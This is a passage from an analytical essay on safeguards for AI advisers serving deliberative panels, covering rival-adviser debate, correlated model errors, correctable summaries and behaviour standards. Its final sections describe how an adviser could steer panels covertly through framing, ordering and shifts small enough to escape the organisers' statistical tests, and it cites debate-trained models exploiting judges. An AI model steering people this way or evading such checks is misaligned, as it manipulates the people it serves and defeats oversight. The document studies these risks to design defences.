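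Rival advisers also need comparable skill, since otherwise members may side with the better arguer. Both experiments with human judges used two copies of the same model. Even two copies may be unevenly matched, because in the debates on moral questions each model was more persuasive when it defended the view it had given beforehand. If a model tends to favour large sacrifices, the copy arguing against them may be the weaker opponent. The gap between different models can be larger. The best of the four models in those debates won more than 70 per cent of the time.

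A human rival would probably struggle too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than human debaters, including four world champions. When an adviser faces a human opponent, organisers could limit it to short replies at human speed. These limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters.

Better AI systems will not necessarily make debate safer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate was the most successful of four tests of oversight, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that models trained to win debates will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. It adds that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from the ones it studied. Two skilled advisers could give a panel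 the most effective framing on each side without helping it reason better.

### Whether two AI systems make different mistakes

A second adviser can catch the first one's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

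Suppose each of two advisers overlooks 20 per cent of misleading framings. If their oversights are independent, both will overlook only 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, both will overlook about 7 per cent. With a correlation of 0.77, both will overlook about 16 per cent, so the second adviser would add little protection. Forecasting errors may not be a good guide to errors about framing, but other tests also suggest that advisers' errors are correlated.

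When AI models got questions about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Members may therefore learn more from hearing a dissenting AI adviser than from letting several advisers vote.

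Choosing better models or models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of AI models from different families still did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Giving two advisers opposite instructions should help, because each then has a reason to look for slanted wording in the other's advice. But neither is likely to challenge an assumption they share. If both treat sacrifice as a matter of money, for instance, members may never hear a proposal to give up time or political power.

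### Summaries that members can correct

The organisers could publish every summary and let members correct it before anyone relies on it. This limits the adviser's power to misdescribe the discussion and gives outsiders a record to check. But members can agree that every sentence is accurate and still overlook what the adviser chose to stress, such as when it reports someone's view correctly but leaves it to the last paragraph.

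Fixed rules for summaries can prevent some of this steering. The adviser could give each position the same number of words and put the paragraphs in random order. The summary could list every proposal with the number of members who support it, so that a casual proposal doesn't gain weight when the adviser restates it. The adviser would still decide which remarks belong to the same position, so members would need the right to regroup them.

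An AI system used to check the summaries could also be swayed by their order. In one set of tests in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers reversed 32 per cent of the weakest AI judge's verdicts and 12 to 15 per cent of the verdicts by stronger ones. An AI checker should therefore see each pair of summaries in both orders, and organisers should not rely on a verdict that changes.

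### Standards for the adviser's behaviour

Forethought's draft instructions tell an adviser not to push any particular view, and to say openly when it is raising a consideration that nobody asked about. In one example, a legislative aide asks which health bills are likely to pass and be popular with voters. The recommended answer covers those first, then separately mentions a pandemic bill that meets neither criterion but could matter enormously.

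This standard works best against hidden additions. It is less effective against steering by wording, because the draft also encourages the adviser to challenge how someone has framed an important decision. A panel could require the adviser to announce each proposed change of wording and let members reject it. It could also require a published reason for the order of questions.

Another of the draft's examples shows why a panel would need more than a standard written for individual users. An executive asks how to frame a small allocation of computing power to an AI safety team. In the recommended answer, the AI says it disagrees but offers an honest way to explain the decision. On a panel, the same standard would let Ruth get private help framing a motion that Omar and Ines oppose. All three could ask for such help, but whoever used the adviser most skilfully would gain an advantage. The organisers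 could publish these requests and replies so that opponents can answer them.

A standard is easier to enforce when the adviser has to show how it applied the standard. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator that has a human-readable rulebook and cites the rules it used for every decision. In two studies totalling 894 participants, the facilitator was told to stay neutral on contested motions, but participants still moved towards the motions by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Discussion alone might have caused this shift, so it does not show that the facilitator steered them. The citations let an auditor check whether the rules permitted each intervention, but they are less useful for finding out why the facilitator chose one permitted intervention over another.

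### Steering within the limits of the tests

An adviser that knows how the organisers test it can aim for shifts small enough that they will probably miss them. With 117 panels in each arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, the organisers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points but only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting one of 2 points. On a budget of 100 million, a 2-point shift would move 2 million. Combining ten experiments of this size would raise the chance of detecting it to about 90 per cent, if the adviser caused the same shift towards the same goal each time and the organisers knew the goal.

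The organisers could also set aside results that are too close to trust. Suppose the same number of panels report the percentage of members voting yes, with the same standard deviation, and two wordings produce equal average support. The margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points. After a shift that large, 33 yes votes in a panel of sixty would still be a majority, but 31 or 32 would not. But if the organisers treated the closer votes as undecided, an adviser that favoured the default could secure it just by making the vote close.

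A better response is to take away the adviser's choice between options that seem equivalent. If the tests find no difference among five orders or five wordings, the panel loses little by drawing one by lot, and the adviser can no longer keep picking the one that slightly helps it. This is harder to do for replies that the adviser writes during a discussion. The organisers could make it write five replies and choose one at random, but if all five stressed the cost of restoring the wetland, the members would still read a reply that stressed it.
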